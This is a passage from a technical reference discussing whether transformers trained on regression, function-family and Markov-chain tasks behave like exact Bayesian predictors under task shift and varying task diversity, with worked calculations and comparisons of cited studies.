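For the shifted tests, Liu and colleagues drew the noise level from distributions centred near 0.5, 2 or 4. The Bayesian predictor kept its training prior, centred near 1. On a task with noise level σ, Q is on average nσ². At a noise level of 4, the squared noise estimate after n examples is therefore about

(20 + 8n)/(19 + n/2).

The table shows how this estimate and the full uncertainty s change as the prompt grows. The last column gives s for a predictor given that the noise level is 4. These figures, and the other predictions for exact Bayesians below, are this reference's calculations from the stated priors. Liu and colleagues do not report them.

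| Examples in the prompt | Noise estimate, training prior | Full uncertainty, training prior | Full uncertainty, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| 25 | 2.64 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 3.09 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

With no examples, the old prior understates the uncertainty by a factor of almost four, because it assumes too little noise and too narrow a spread of weights. Over the first 25 examples, the full uncertainty barely changes, because the noise estimate rises while the uncertainty about the weights falls. After 100 examples the noise estimate is still 14% too low, and it would take more than 300 to bring it within 5% of the true value.

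In Liu and colleagues' plots, the Bayesian predictor moves towards the correct noise level in all three tests. For the test at noise level 4, Liu and colleagues also computed a Bayesian predictor with the shifted prior. The two Bayesian predictors converged, as expected once the examples outweigh the prior.

The transformers departed from the Bayesian predictor when the shift was large, and less so when the shift was small or the pool of training tasks was large. At a noise level of 4, the transformer trained on the small pool gave uncertainties much like those the Bayesian predictor gives on ordinary training tasks. With more training tasks, the transformers' uncertainties moved closer to those the Bayesian predictor gives on the shifted tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the transformers did not necessarily perform Bayesian inference under task shift.

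*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) also reports that larger noise shifts do more harm, in this case to transformers trained to produce samples from a posterior. Doubling the noise variance had only a small effect, while quadrupling it lowered performance by 9.3% on a test that uses a classifier to compare sets of samples. Liu and colleagues' largest shift was much more severe, since raising the noise level from 1 to 4 multiplies the variance by 16.

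Limited expressive power does not obviously explain the failure. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct weights with which a transformer computes both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian process prediction. Each layer performs one step of an iterative solver, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. But the construction assumes a known noise level, so the predictive variance depends only on the inputs, whereas Liu and colleagues' transformers also had to infer the noise level from the outputs. Kang and colleagues sketch an extension to Gaussian processes whose settings are uncertain, but leave its full treatment to later work.

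### What a Bayesian with the pool as its prior would do

The Bayesian predictor for the training sequences has a prior that puts equal weight on each task in the pool and no weight on any other task, so it could not have reached a noise level of 4 either.

Under the continuous prior, a noise level above 2 has a probability of about 1 in 2.9 million. A pool of 65,536 tasks has about a 2% chance of containing at least one such task, and a pool of 4,096 has about a 0.1% chance. A level of 4 or more has a probability of around 1 in 10¹⁷, so it would almost certainly not have appeared in training, even with a new task for every sequence. The table compares the noise estimate under the continuous prior after 100 examples with the typical lowest and highest noise levels in each pool.

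| True noise level | Noise estimate, continuous prior | Range in a pool of 4,096 | Range in a pool of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 to 1.61 | 0.67 to 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.71 to 1.61 | 0.67 to 1.78 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 0.71 to 1.61 | 0.67 to 1.78 |

*Position* (2025), an essay on prior-data fitted networks, notes that when the true task is outside the prior, exact inference converges on a task that is close to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence but necessarily wrong. With no examples, the pool-prior Bayesian would give about the same uncertainty as the continuous-prior one, near 3, because the pool's tasks make different predictions. At a noise level of 4, the outputs are so far from what any task in the pool predicts that small differences in fit produce very large likelihood ratios. The posterior would therefore settle on one task after a handful of examples, and s would drop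 to that task's noise level, below 2.

So a pool-prior Bayesian would also differ from Liu and colleagues' comparison predictor, most at a noise level of 4 and somewhat less with the larger pool. At 0.5 and 2, the pools contain noise levels close to the continuous-prior estimate, so the noise estimates alone would hardly distinguish the two Bayesians after 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern and read it as evidence against Bayesian inference.

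The tests on fresh tasks, however, are evidence that the transformers were not purely pool-prior Bayesians. In eight dimensions, even a large pool is sparse. For a typical new task with a noise level of 1, the closest weight vector in a pool of 65,536 lies at a squared distance of about 0.75, and the closest in a pool of 4,096 at about 1.5. Late in the prompt, a predictor restricted to the pool would have a mean squared error of roughly 1.75 with the larger pool and 2.5 with the smaller one, compared with about 1.09 for the continuous-prior Bayesian. Liu and colleagues report that both transformers stayed close to the continuous-prior Bayesian on fresh tasks, so they must have learned to estimate weights that were not in their pools.

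The same evidence shows that Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that the small-pool transformer has no in-context learning ability and relies on information stored in its weights. Its uncertainty at a noise level of 4 seems to fit that description, but a model that could not learn from a prompt would have predicted fresh tasks badly even at ordinary noise levels.

The results would better fit a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers the weights smoothly, as the continuous prior does, but excludes noise levels above 1.8. The continuous prior gives those levels a probability below 1 in 100,000, so excluding them would hardly change the predictor's loss in distribution. But at a noise level of 4, its noise estimate would stay below 1.8, while the estimate from the continuous prior rose to 3.45. Two exact Bayesian predictors can therefore have almost the same loss in distribution and still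 give noise estimates that differ by about a factor of two under shift.

Sixteen times as many tasks raise the highest noise level in the pool only from about 1.6 to 1.8, so the range of noise levels in training could explain only a similarly small move by the transformer toward the continuous-prior curve. If a transformer's noise estimate rose well above 1.8, it would exceed every noise level in its pool, which the estimate of an exact Bayesian with either restricted prior could not do.

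Transformers can extrapolate in this way to weights outside their training range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regressions whose weight vectors all lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. An exact Bayesian with that prior can at best pick the permitted vector nearest to the true one. In tests without noise, transformers trained with a maximum angle of about 120 degrees or more predicted well for weight vectors in every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed one. Goddard and colleagues attribute this directly to the transformers' failure to fit the optimal Bayesian solution. If Liu and colleagues' transformers had extrapolated successfully to a noise level of 4 after training on pools with noise levels below 2, that would have been evidence of the same kind of failure.

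The network may also be only approximately Bayesian, and less accurate where training data were scarce. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) separate the error due to a network's prior from its amortization error, the amount by which the network misses the exact predictions for that prior. They find that the networks generally recover those predictions very well, but some amortization error remains even in larger models, especially in settings that are rare under the prior. This error shows up as disagreement between independently trained networks. A noise level of 4 is an extreme case of a rare setting. If several of Liu and colleagues' transformers, trained identically on the same pool, gave different answers there, approximation error would be a more natural explanation than a shared prior.

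The experiment therefore refutes the claim that these transformers make the same predictions off distribution as a Bayesian with the continuous prior. It leaves open whether they approximate a Bayesian with a narrower prior. That hypothesis can be tested only if the prior is fixed before looking at the results, since almost any curve would fit some prior chosen afterwards. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measure how far a transformer's predictions lie from those of two Bayesian predictors specified in advance, one with the pool as its prior and one with the continuous distribution. They find that the transformer's relative distance from the two depends on the number of tasks and the length of training. Adding the pool-prior curve to Liu and colleagues' plots would have allowed the same comparison at each noise level.

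### Weights paired with noise levels

Liu and colleagues avoid part of this ambiguity in an experiment that swaps the pairings of weights and noise levels. The noise levels all occurred in training, and only their combination with the weights was new. In training, positive weights came with noise levels of 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 to 0.7, and negative weights with 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.7 to 0.9. On the swapped tasks, at most about 80% of the transformer's values of s fell in the correct ranges, and this share declined steadily after about 40,000 training steps.

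This reference has again calculated what an exact Bayesian with the training prior would predict. In a swapped task with positive weights and a noise level of 0.4, the signs of the weights are beyond doubt after 100 examples, and the residuals give a noise estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.03. But the prior rules out every level between 0.3 and 0.5 for positive weights. Of the two nearest permitted values, the data favour 0.5 over 0.3 by about 200 to 1, so the predictor's noise estimate settles just above 0.5. Other cases work in the same way.

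| Weights | True noise level | Noise estimate of the exact Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.35 | just below 0.3 |
| Positive | 0.40 | just above 0.5 |
| Positive | 0.80 | just below 0.7 |
| Negative | 0.20 | just above 0.3 |
| Negative | 0.55 | just below 0.5 |
| Negative | 0.65 | just above 0.7 |

All of these estimates lie in the wrong ranges. The measured accuracy would still not be zero, because s also includes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. After 100 examples this adds about 4%, which moves some estimates from just below 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to just above, where they would count as correct. That can happen for fewer than half of the swapped tasks, so an exact Bayesian would score below 50%, compared with the transformer's peak of 80%.

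A much simpler predictor, one that estimated the noise from the residuals and ignored the pairing, would score about as well as the transformer at its peak. After 100 examples, it would land in the correct ranges roughly 80% of the time, with mistakes mainly at noise levels near the edge of a range. The peak is therefore what one would expect from a network that had learned to estimate noise but not yet which noise levels go with which weights.

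Most wrong answers during the later decline followed the training pairing. So the decline seems to reflect the model moving from a method that happened to work better on the swapped tasks towards the exact Bayesian.

Learning the pairing also lowers the training loss very little, which may be why the network learned it late. A Bayesian predictor that knows the possible weights and noise levels but treats them as independent gives each training task half the prior probability density that the exact Bayesian does. For predictors that output full probability distributions, correcting this factor of two can save at most one bit over the whole sequence, or 0.01 bits per prediction over 100 predictions. A network could therefore have nearly optimal loss before it learned the pairing.

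Liu and colleagues support the general pattern with a theoretical example. They analyse a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, trained at one noise level and tested at another. As training continues, its loss at the training noise level keeps falling, while its loss at the other level can either rise throughout or fall and then rise. One of its learned parameters converges to a value that depends on the training noise level, so the weights contain information about that level.

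Models trained on pools of tasks drift similarly towards the prior used in training. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on a pool of 32 regression tasks. It first approximated the Bayesian predictor for the continuous distribution, and later the Bayesian predictor for the pool. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same order in three kinds of task when the pool was medium-sized. Longer training brought these models closer to the Bayesian predictor for their training data but made them worse on new tasks.

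For the paired tasks, the only evidence for such a move is which ranges the answers fell in, and a cruder rule could produce the same counts. For instance, a network might recognise positive weights and return a typical noise level for them, such as 0.6, regardless of the residuals. The exact Bayesian would instead answer just above 0.5 when the true level was 0.4, and just below 0.3 when it was 0.35. A plot of the network's answers against the true noise level would show whether its wrong answers cluster near 0.3 and 0.5.

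## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

When training tasks come from a finite pool, a transformer can be compared with two Bayesian predictors. One uses the pool as its prior and is optimal on the training tasks. The other uses the continuous distribution from which the pool was drawn and is optimal on new tasks. Liu and colleagues used only the second in their noise-level study. Other researchers have computed both and varied the number of distinct tasks in the pool, called the task diversity, to see which predictor a transformer matches.

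### Two Bayesian predictors for the same pool

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up this comparison for linear regression. The weights come from a standard normal distribution, and the noise variance σ² is known. Suppose the pool holds M weight vectors, w₁ to w_M. After a prompt of examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the Bayesian predictor with the pool as its prior estimates the weights as

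ŵ_pool = Σₘ aₘwₘ / Σₘ aₘ, where aₘ = exp[−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)² / (2σ²)].

The number aₘ is proportional to the likelihood of the outputs under task m, so the estimate is a likelihood-weighted average of the pool tasks. For the normal distribution behind the pool, the Bayesian predictor is again ridge regression, here with a penalty of σ²:

ŵ_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This formula contains no pool tasks at all.

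The table compares the two predictors' estimates of the weight in a small example. Each task has a single weight, and the pool contains three tasks, with weights −1, 0.5 and 2. The noise variance is 0.25. Every input is 1, and the outputs happen to contain no noise.

| Examples | Pool predictor, true weight 0.5 | Ridge, true weight 0.5 | Pool predictor, true weight 1 | Ridge, true weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
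| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The pool predictor is right from the first example when the true weight is 0.5, which is in the pool. When the true weight is 1, which is not in the pool, its estimate gets worse as examples accumulate, because they lead it to assign more and more probability to the closest task in the pool.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that, for a fixed prompt, the pool predictor converges to ridge regression as the pool grows. Ridge regression is therefore nearly optimal on a very large pool, but with any finite pool a model can lower its training loss further by specialising in the pool tasks. On training tasks, the two predictors also become more similar as the prompt gets longer, though sometimes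 slowly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares predictors for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. With 128 tasks in the pool, a pool predictor that uses pairs of neighbouring items comes close to its best performance after about 100 items, while its counterpart with a continuous prior needs about 10,000 items to perform comparably.

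### A threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks

Raventós and colleagues used tasks with 8 dimensions, 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. They trained their main model, an eight-layer transformer, on 500,000 batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences. Every sequence had new inputs and new noise, but its task came from the pool.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the pool predictor. It was nearly optimal on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its loss moved from the pool predictor's towards ridge regression's on both training and new tasks.

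This gradual shift could simply mean that the larger pools needed more training. To check, Raventós and colleagues kept each pool fixed and increased the number of training sequences, first with larger batches and then with more steps. As one would expect, extra training brought the model closer to the pool predictor for pools of up to 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴). From 32,768 tasks (2¹⁵) upwards, however, it made the model's predictions more like ridge regression, even on new tasks. The task diversity threshold is the pool size at which the effect of extra training changes direction.

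A rough calculation shows that the two predictors are still far apart at 32,768 tasks. After 15 examples, the pool predictor nearly always identifies which pool task generated a training prompt, so its squared error is close to the noise variance, while ridge regression's is about 0.3 above it. For a typical new task, the nearest vector in the pool is at a squared distance of about 0.9, so the pool predictor's error is at least about 0.9 above the noise variance, while ridge regression's is still about 0.3 above it. A transformer that matches ridge regression at this point therefore has a higher training loss than the pool predictor but predicts new tasks much better.

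These results show that Bayesian behaviour and good generalisation can each occur without the other. The model trained on 64 tasks fails on new tasks because it is Bayes-optimal for its training data, whereas the model trained on 32,768 tasks succeeds on new ones because it has not reached that optimum.

Aswadi and colleagues use the same pair of predictors as reference points for the posteriors that they recover from trained transformers.

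### Between the training tasks

Raventós and colleagues tested the transformer on tasks far from any in the pool by interpolating between the weight vectors of pairs of pool tasks. They kept each interpolated vector's length at the average of the pair's lengths, because the midpoint vector would otherwise often be short, making the task easy. With 32 tasks in the pool, the transformer's error followed that of the pool predictor all along the path. With 1,024 tasks, it beat the pool predictor in the middle but did worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression even at the midpoint, where the pool predictor failed.

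Imprecise storage of individual pool tasks is not enough to explain the transformer's performance on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation with a smoothed pool predictor, whose prior replaces each pool task with a narrow Gaussian. They chose the Gaussian width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.

Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller, four-layer model for much longer. Its threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and stayed there when they extended training to 2 million steps with batches of 512. In a run of that length, each task in a pool of 4,096 appears about 250,000 times. For most smaller pools, the model came closest to ridge regression at some step t* and then moved away. This t* grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks should only roughly double it. Yet for pools above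 1,024 tasks, the distance from ridge regression was still falling at the last step. They take this departure from the power law as a sign that the learning dynamics change at the threshold, but note that training was finite and used a decaying learning rate.

The threshold also depends on the problem and the model:

- **Dimension.** The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it grew about in proportion to the dimension. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of weight vectors grows exponentially.
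- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty that shrinks the network's weights during training. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made performance worse.
- **Model size.** Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold. Making the main model wider had no effect.

The effects of weight decay and of the small model's size suggest that a network with more capacity can fit a larger pool of training tasks. The main model may already have had enough capacity for width not to matter.

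### Mixtures of function families

Panwar and colleagues asked a similar question about whole families of functions. To generate a training sequence, they first drew a family, such as linear functions or decision trees, and then a function from it. The Bayesian prediction for such a mixture is

Σⱼ P(family j | prompt) × (Bayesian prediction within family j).

As the examples come in, the weights in this formula shift towards the right family, so a predictor that follows it does not need separate steps for recognising the family and solving the problem. The regressions with a first weight near 3 or −3, where the transformer matched the exact Bayesian predictor, were one such mixture. For mixtures with neural networks or decision trees, where the exact answer is intractable, Panwar and colleagues found that one transformer trained on the mixture performed as well as transformers trained on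 the single families.

They also showed that an apparent bias towards simple functions can come from the prior. They trained a transformer on sums of sine and cosine waves with frequencies from 0 to 10. After two examples, the function implied by its predictions gave similar weight to all the frequencies. They then trained another on a mixture of ten families with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10, and it favoured low frequencies on short prompts. A Bayesian predictor would too, because a frequency of 1 occurs in all ten families and a frequency of 10 in only one. When they weighted training towards high frequencies, the transformer favoured those instead.

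The match broke down when they limited the number of families in training. Ten inputs have 55 products of two inputs, counting squares, and each family used ten of these, which gives about 29 billion possible families. Training used between 10 and 5,000 of them. The transformer did badly on the other families when it was trained on few. As the number grew, its performance on them approached that of a transformer trained on the full range of families, which stood in for the Bayesian predictor, and that of Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Meanwhile, its error on the training families rose until it was almost the same as its error on the others.

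### Generalising first and forgetting later

Panwar and colleagues also tracked the linear regression models during training. With pools of 128 to 2,048 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell to the level of ridge regression, then rose to end between those of ridge regression and the pool predictor. They call this rise forgetting, and found more of it in higher dimensions. Models trained on up to 8 tasks never generalised, and those trained on 4,096 or more generalised without forgetting.

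Carroll and colleagues replicated the effect in two-layer transformers and named it transient ridge. Each of their task pools contained all the tasks in the smaller pools, so they could compare every model on one shared task. They recorded the models' predictions on this task throughout training and reduced them to two dimensions, which captured 27.5% of the variation. For pools of intermediate size, the models' paths through this space bent towards ridge regression before turning towards the pool predictor.

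Carroll and colleagues propose that training can produce the less accurate solution because it balances loss against complexity, and that this balance shifts over time. Early training favours a simple solution with a moderate loss. As training continues, small differences in loss matter more, and a complex solution with a lower loss becomes favoured. They estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how tightly a low loss constrains the network's weights, and report that the estimates support their explanation.

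*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a model of text simple enough to solve mathematically. Each document comes from one of a fixed number of topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the general in-context solution appears first and is later replaced by one specialised in the training topics. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. The specialised solution's loss exceeds its final value by about P/(2S), where P is the number of parameters in the process that generates the data and S is the number of training tokens (words or other items). With 100,000 parameters and 10 million tokens, the excess is 0.005. More topics mean more parameters, so specialising takes more data. In real transformers, the loss on documents like those in training varied with the number of tokens per parameter as predicted.

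### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the trade-off into a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs. They studied linear regression, a classification problem, and a problem they call balls and urns, in which the model sees balls drawn from one of several urns and predicts the type of the next. In each, they located the transformer h between the pool predictor and the continuous-prior predictor with the relative distance

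½ + [d(h, continuous) − d(h, pool)] / [2 d(continuous, pool)],

where d measures the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 for a transformer that matches the continuous-prior predictor and 1 for one that matches the pool predictor.

Their explanation treats training itself as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as rival hypotheses. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the pool predictor are

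η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_pool^β − K_cont^β).

ΔL is how much lower the pool predictor's average loss on training sequences is than the other predictor's. The exponent α reflects that networks use their data inefficiently, so evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. K_pool and K_cont measure the complexity of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing each predictor's program, together with any data it needs, and taking the size of the smallest file. The pool predictor has to store every task, so K_pool grows with the pool, while K_cont stays the same.

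The predicted output is then

p × (pool prediction) + (1 − p) × (continuous-prior prediction), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

With a small pool, the two predictors are about equally complex and the pool predictor has a clearly lower loss, so it dominates almost at once. With a medium-sized pool, the complexity term is larger at first and the loss term is larger later, which produces the forgetting. With a large pool, K_pool is high and ΔL is small, so the switch may not happen within any practical amount of training. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch as the ratio of the complexity term to γΔL, raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If α were 0.5, for example, doubling that ratio would quadruple the time.

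Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ for each configuration of the problem and the network, using 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and holding back the rest. Across 72 sets of runs, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs in regression. Its rank correlation with their outputs was 0.97 in balls and urns, and it matched 92% of them in classification. The fitted p also correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or higher, although the fit had not used that distance. Removing any of the three parameters made the account clearly worse.

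The formula also predicted that the time of the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the balls and urns experiments, which ran for up to 10 million steps, although the last two measured times departed from the prediction. Wider networks stayed closer to the pool predictor and, in the fit, this corresponded to a smaller complexity penalty. This is consistent with Raventós and colleagues' result for their small model.

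However, some transformers trained with a constant learning rate stopped short of the pool predictor when the formula predicted they would reach it. A decaying learning rate helped, but in regression the benefit disappeared when the warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500. In some classification runs, the compressed files did not reflect how much more easily transformers seem to memorise a few items than copy from the prompt, and the researchers multiplied one complexity estimate by five to get a good fit.

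### Whether the threshold is permanent

According to the formula, a model trained on any finite pool with a positive ΔL should eventually behave like the pool predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore reject Raventós and colleagues' view that models above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance kept rising towards the pool predictor even though the models generalised well throughout.

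This disagreement is partly about measurement. Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart, and a transformer's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while its distance from the pool predictor falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The transformer has moved closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues found, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.30. Both can happen while a network is still reducing errors unrelated to the choice of prior.

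For new tasks, the important question is whether the distance from ridge regression eventually starts to grow. Wurgaft and colleagues expect this but did not observe it in those runs, which used 12.8 million sequences, a tenth as many as Raventós and colleagues' standard runs. The long runs with the small model give some reason to doubt that the growth would start soon, but they cannot rule out that it would start eventually, because a time that grows faster than the number of tasks can easily exceed the length of any experiment.

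### The number of tasks or the shape of the pool

Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer a mathematical reason for the order of events in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They analysed kernel machines, which fit a weighted sum of fixed functions of the prompt and, unlike transformers, do not learn new features. These machines learn the pool predictor piece by piece, starting with low-degree polynomials.

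The first piece is the average of the training tasks. The next, (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·x_new, has degree three because it multiplies an output, its input and the new input. For independent inputs of unit variance, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is roughly the number of examples times the true weights, so this piece is a rough form of ridge regression and works for any task. Later pieces have higher degrees and pull the prediction towards individual pool tasks. Their size depends on finer statistics of the pool, such as skewness and kurtosis (roughly, how heavy its tails are). On this account, a model that generalises has underfitted the pool predictor.

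Larger pools help because a large sample from a normal distribution has nearly normal statistics, which leaves little for the later pieces to learn. If so, the number of tasks should not matter in itself. Turnbull and Simon tested this in two ways. One test, in three dimensions, used a pool of only four tasks, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their mean and covariance matched those of the normal distribution. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from this pool and did not memorise the tasks within a billion samples.

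They also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, all with the same mean and covariance. With an ordinary random pool, the model first approached ridge regression and then memorised the pool. When they reduced the pool's excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual value, memorising began later. When they removed the excess kurtosis entirely, the model kept generalising until the end of training. So task diversity, measured by the number of tasks, is only a proxy, at least for tasks from a normal distribution.

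The theory describes transformers less completely than it describes kernel machines. In Turnbull and Simon's approximation, the degree-three piece recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the ridge solution, where L is the number of examples and d is the dimension. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, that is 64%, so a transformer that closely matches ridge regression must have learned more than this piece. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that transformers learn another useful piece, of degree five, earlier than kernel machines do.

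### A different prior or no prior

Raventós and colleagues describe their models above the threshold as non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution. That qualification matters because ridge regression is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for a normal prior. When the pool came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, models above the threshold approached the Bayesian predictor for that distribution rather than defaulting to ridge regression, so they had evidently learned something about the distribution behind the pool. For these models, "non-Bayesian" is best read as "Bayesian in behaviour, with a prior other than the pool".

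It is harder to say that the models arrived at this prior by Bayesian reasoning about the training data. In the standard runs with 32,768 tasks, each task occurred about 3,900 times. An ideal statistician would notice that the same tasks kept returning and adopt the pool as the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues account for the difference by assuming inefficient use of data and a penalty on complexity, and conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given those constraints. The held-out fits make this a useful description of training. But Turnbull and Simon derive the same order of events from polynomials being learned in order of degree, without hypotheses or posterior odds, so the order alone is not evidence that training is a form of inference.

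With medium-sized pools, the trained model doesn't behave like a Bayesian with either prior, and it may not behave like a Bayesian with any prior. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weight p depends on training but not on the prompt, whereas a Bayesian whose prior mixed the pool and the continuous distribution would update that weight with each example in the prompt.

The two-coin example shows how much this can matter. After 52 heads and 48 tails, the predictor for the 0.2 and 0.8 coins gives heads a probability of 0.80, and the uniform-prior predictor gives 0.52. Averaging the two with fixed equal weights gives 0.66. A Bayesian predictor that started with equal probability on the two-coin prior and the uniform prior would favour the uniform prior by about 80 million to one, so it would give heads a probability of 0.52.

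Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from training tasks, so its success does not show how the weight behaves on new tasks. A direct test would give a model trained on a medium-sized pool of tasks increasingly long prompts from a new task. If the model is Bayesian with a mixed prior, its predictions should converge to those of ridge regression. If the weight is fixed, a constant share of the pool predictor's error should remain. Raventós and colleagues' interpolation test with 1,024 tasks cannot distinguish these cases, because the loss averaged over all prompt lengths would exceed ridge regression's in both.

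## Experiments with sequences from outside the training family

When training uses a finite pool of tasks, it is often unclear which prior to attribute to the transformer. Feder and Urbanke avoid this problem by drawing new hidden parameters for every training sequence. This makes the training prior known, so one can calculate what an exact Bayesian with that prior would predict on sequences from a source the prior excludes. In most of their tests, transformers made almost the same errors as this Bayesian. Two other groups found transformers whose predictions differed from the Bayesian's, and these were worse in one case and arguably better in the other.

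### Tokens that encode two independent chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A transition matrix lists those probabilities, with one row for each current state. In Feder and Urbanke's main source, each token stands for a pair (u, v). Each coordinate takes one of eight values, giving 64 tokens, and follows its own Markov chain. Every sequence has two new 8 × 8 transition matrices, one for each coordinate. A setting called depth, drawn from 1 to 8 for each coordinate, controls how strongly the rows concentrate on a few next values. The code that assigns tokens to pairs stays the same throughout training.

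Knowing that the coordinates are independent helps a great deal, because two 8 × 8 matrices have only 112 free probabilities, while a general matrix for 64 tokens has 4,032. A two-layer transformer trained on 6.4 million sequences learned to use this independence. Feder and Urbanke measure its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of a predictor that knows the matrices. After 1,024 tokens from an ordinary source with both depths at 4, the transformer's regret was 0.066 bits per token and the Bayesian predictor's was 0.062.

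### Relabelled tokens

In the first test outside the training family, Feder and Urbanke randomly shuffled the 64 token labels and kept the new labelling fixed throughout the sequence. Someone who knew the new labelling could predict the sequence as well as before. The transformer and the Bayesian received no information about the change, and under the old labelling the two coordinates are no longer independent.

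A small example shows why the Bayesian cannot recover. Suppose each coordinate has two values, so that the tokens are 00, 01, 10 and 11. In one sequence, the first coordinate is a new fair coin toss at each step and the second is always 0, so only 00 and 10 occur. Swapping the labels 10 and 11 turns this into a random series of 00 and 11. A predictor that gives each of these two tokens a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit per token. Under the old code, however, each coordinate separately looks like fair coin tosses, so a Bayesian that allows only for independent coordinates ends up giving all four tokens a probability of 1/4. Its loss is two bits per token, even though 01 and 10 never appear. More data don't help, because no pair of independent chains can represent two random coordinates that always agree.

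In general, the Bayesian's regret approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

U and V are the coordinates of the current token under the old code, and U′ and V′ are those of the next token. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about A once B is known. In the small example, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

For the 64-token sources with depth 4, Feder and Urbanke calculated a limit of 2.237 bits from the matrices and the shuffled labels, without fitting anything to the transformer. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian's regret was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. Two larger transformers with four layers had regrets of 2.300 and 2.305 bits. Giving all 64 tokens equal probability would result in a regret of 2.89 bits, only about 0.6 bits worse than the old code.

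### Matrices that change in mid-sequence

In another test, the labels kept their usual meaning, but after 256 tokens Feder and Urbanke replaced the transition matrix of one or both coordinates. An exact Bayesian with the training prior assumes that one pair of matrices generated the whole sequence, so it continues to treat the old tokens as evidence. If the prior on each row is uniform, for example, the probability that one value follows another is

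(times it has followed so far + 1)/(visits to the row + 8).

After 1,024 tokens, a typical row has about 32 visits from before the change and 96 from after it. The old matrix therefore still has about a quarter of the weight in the forecast. A predictor that discarded the old tokens would do better.

The table gives the regret, in bits, of the Bayesian and the two-layer transformer after 1,024 tokens.

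| Test sequences | Bayesian, depth 1 | Transformer, depth 1 | Bayesian, depth 4 | Transformer, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Relabelled | 1.039 | 1.040 | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| One new matrix | 0.153 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new matrices | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.417 | 0.416 |

Feder and Urbanke also derived a relation between the last two rows. The log losses of independent coordinates add up, so two new matrices should raise the Bayesian's regret by twice as much as one. At depth 4, one new matrix raised the transformer's regret by 0.173 bits, which predicts 0.345 for two. The measured rise was 0.350. As Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and symmetrically would show this doubling, so it tests only whether the transformer still treats them that way. The regrets in the table test whether it adapts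 as slowly as the Bayesian.

### Why matching errors are informative

Relabelled sequences separate methods that ordinary sequences hardly distinguish, because every good method eventually approaches the true probabilities on ordinary sequences. Given enough tokens, a method that tabulated transitions among all 64 labels would reduce its regret on relabelled sequences to zero. The Bayesian predictor's regret stays above 2 bits because of an assumption that was true in training but is false in the test. A transformer with the same regret has very probably retained the same assumption. The two predictors' probabilities also agreed closely, with an average divergence below 0.005 bits in every condition after 1,024 tokens.

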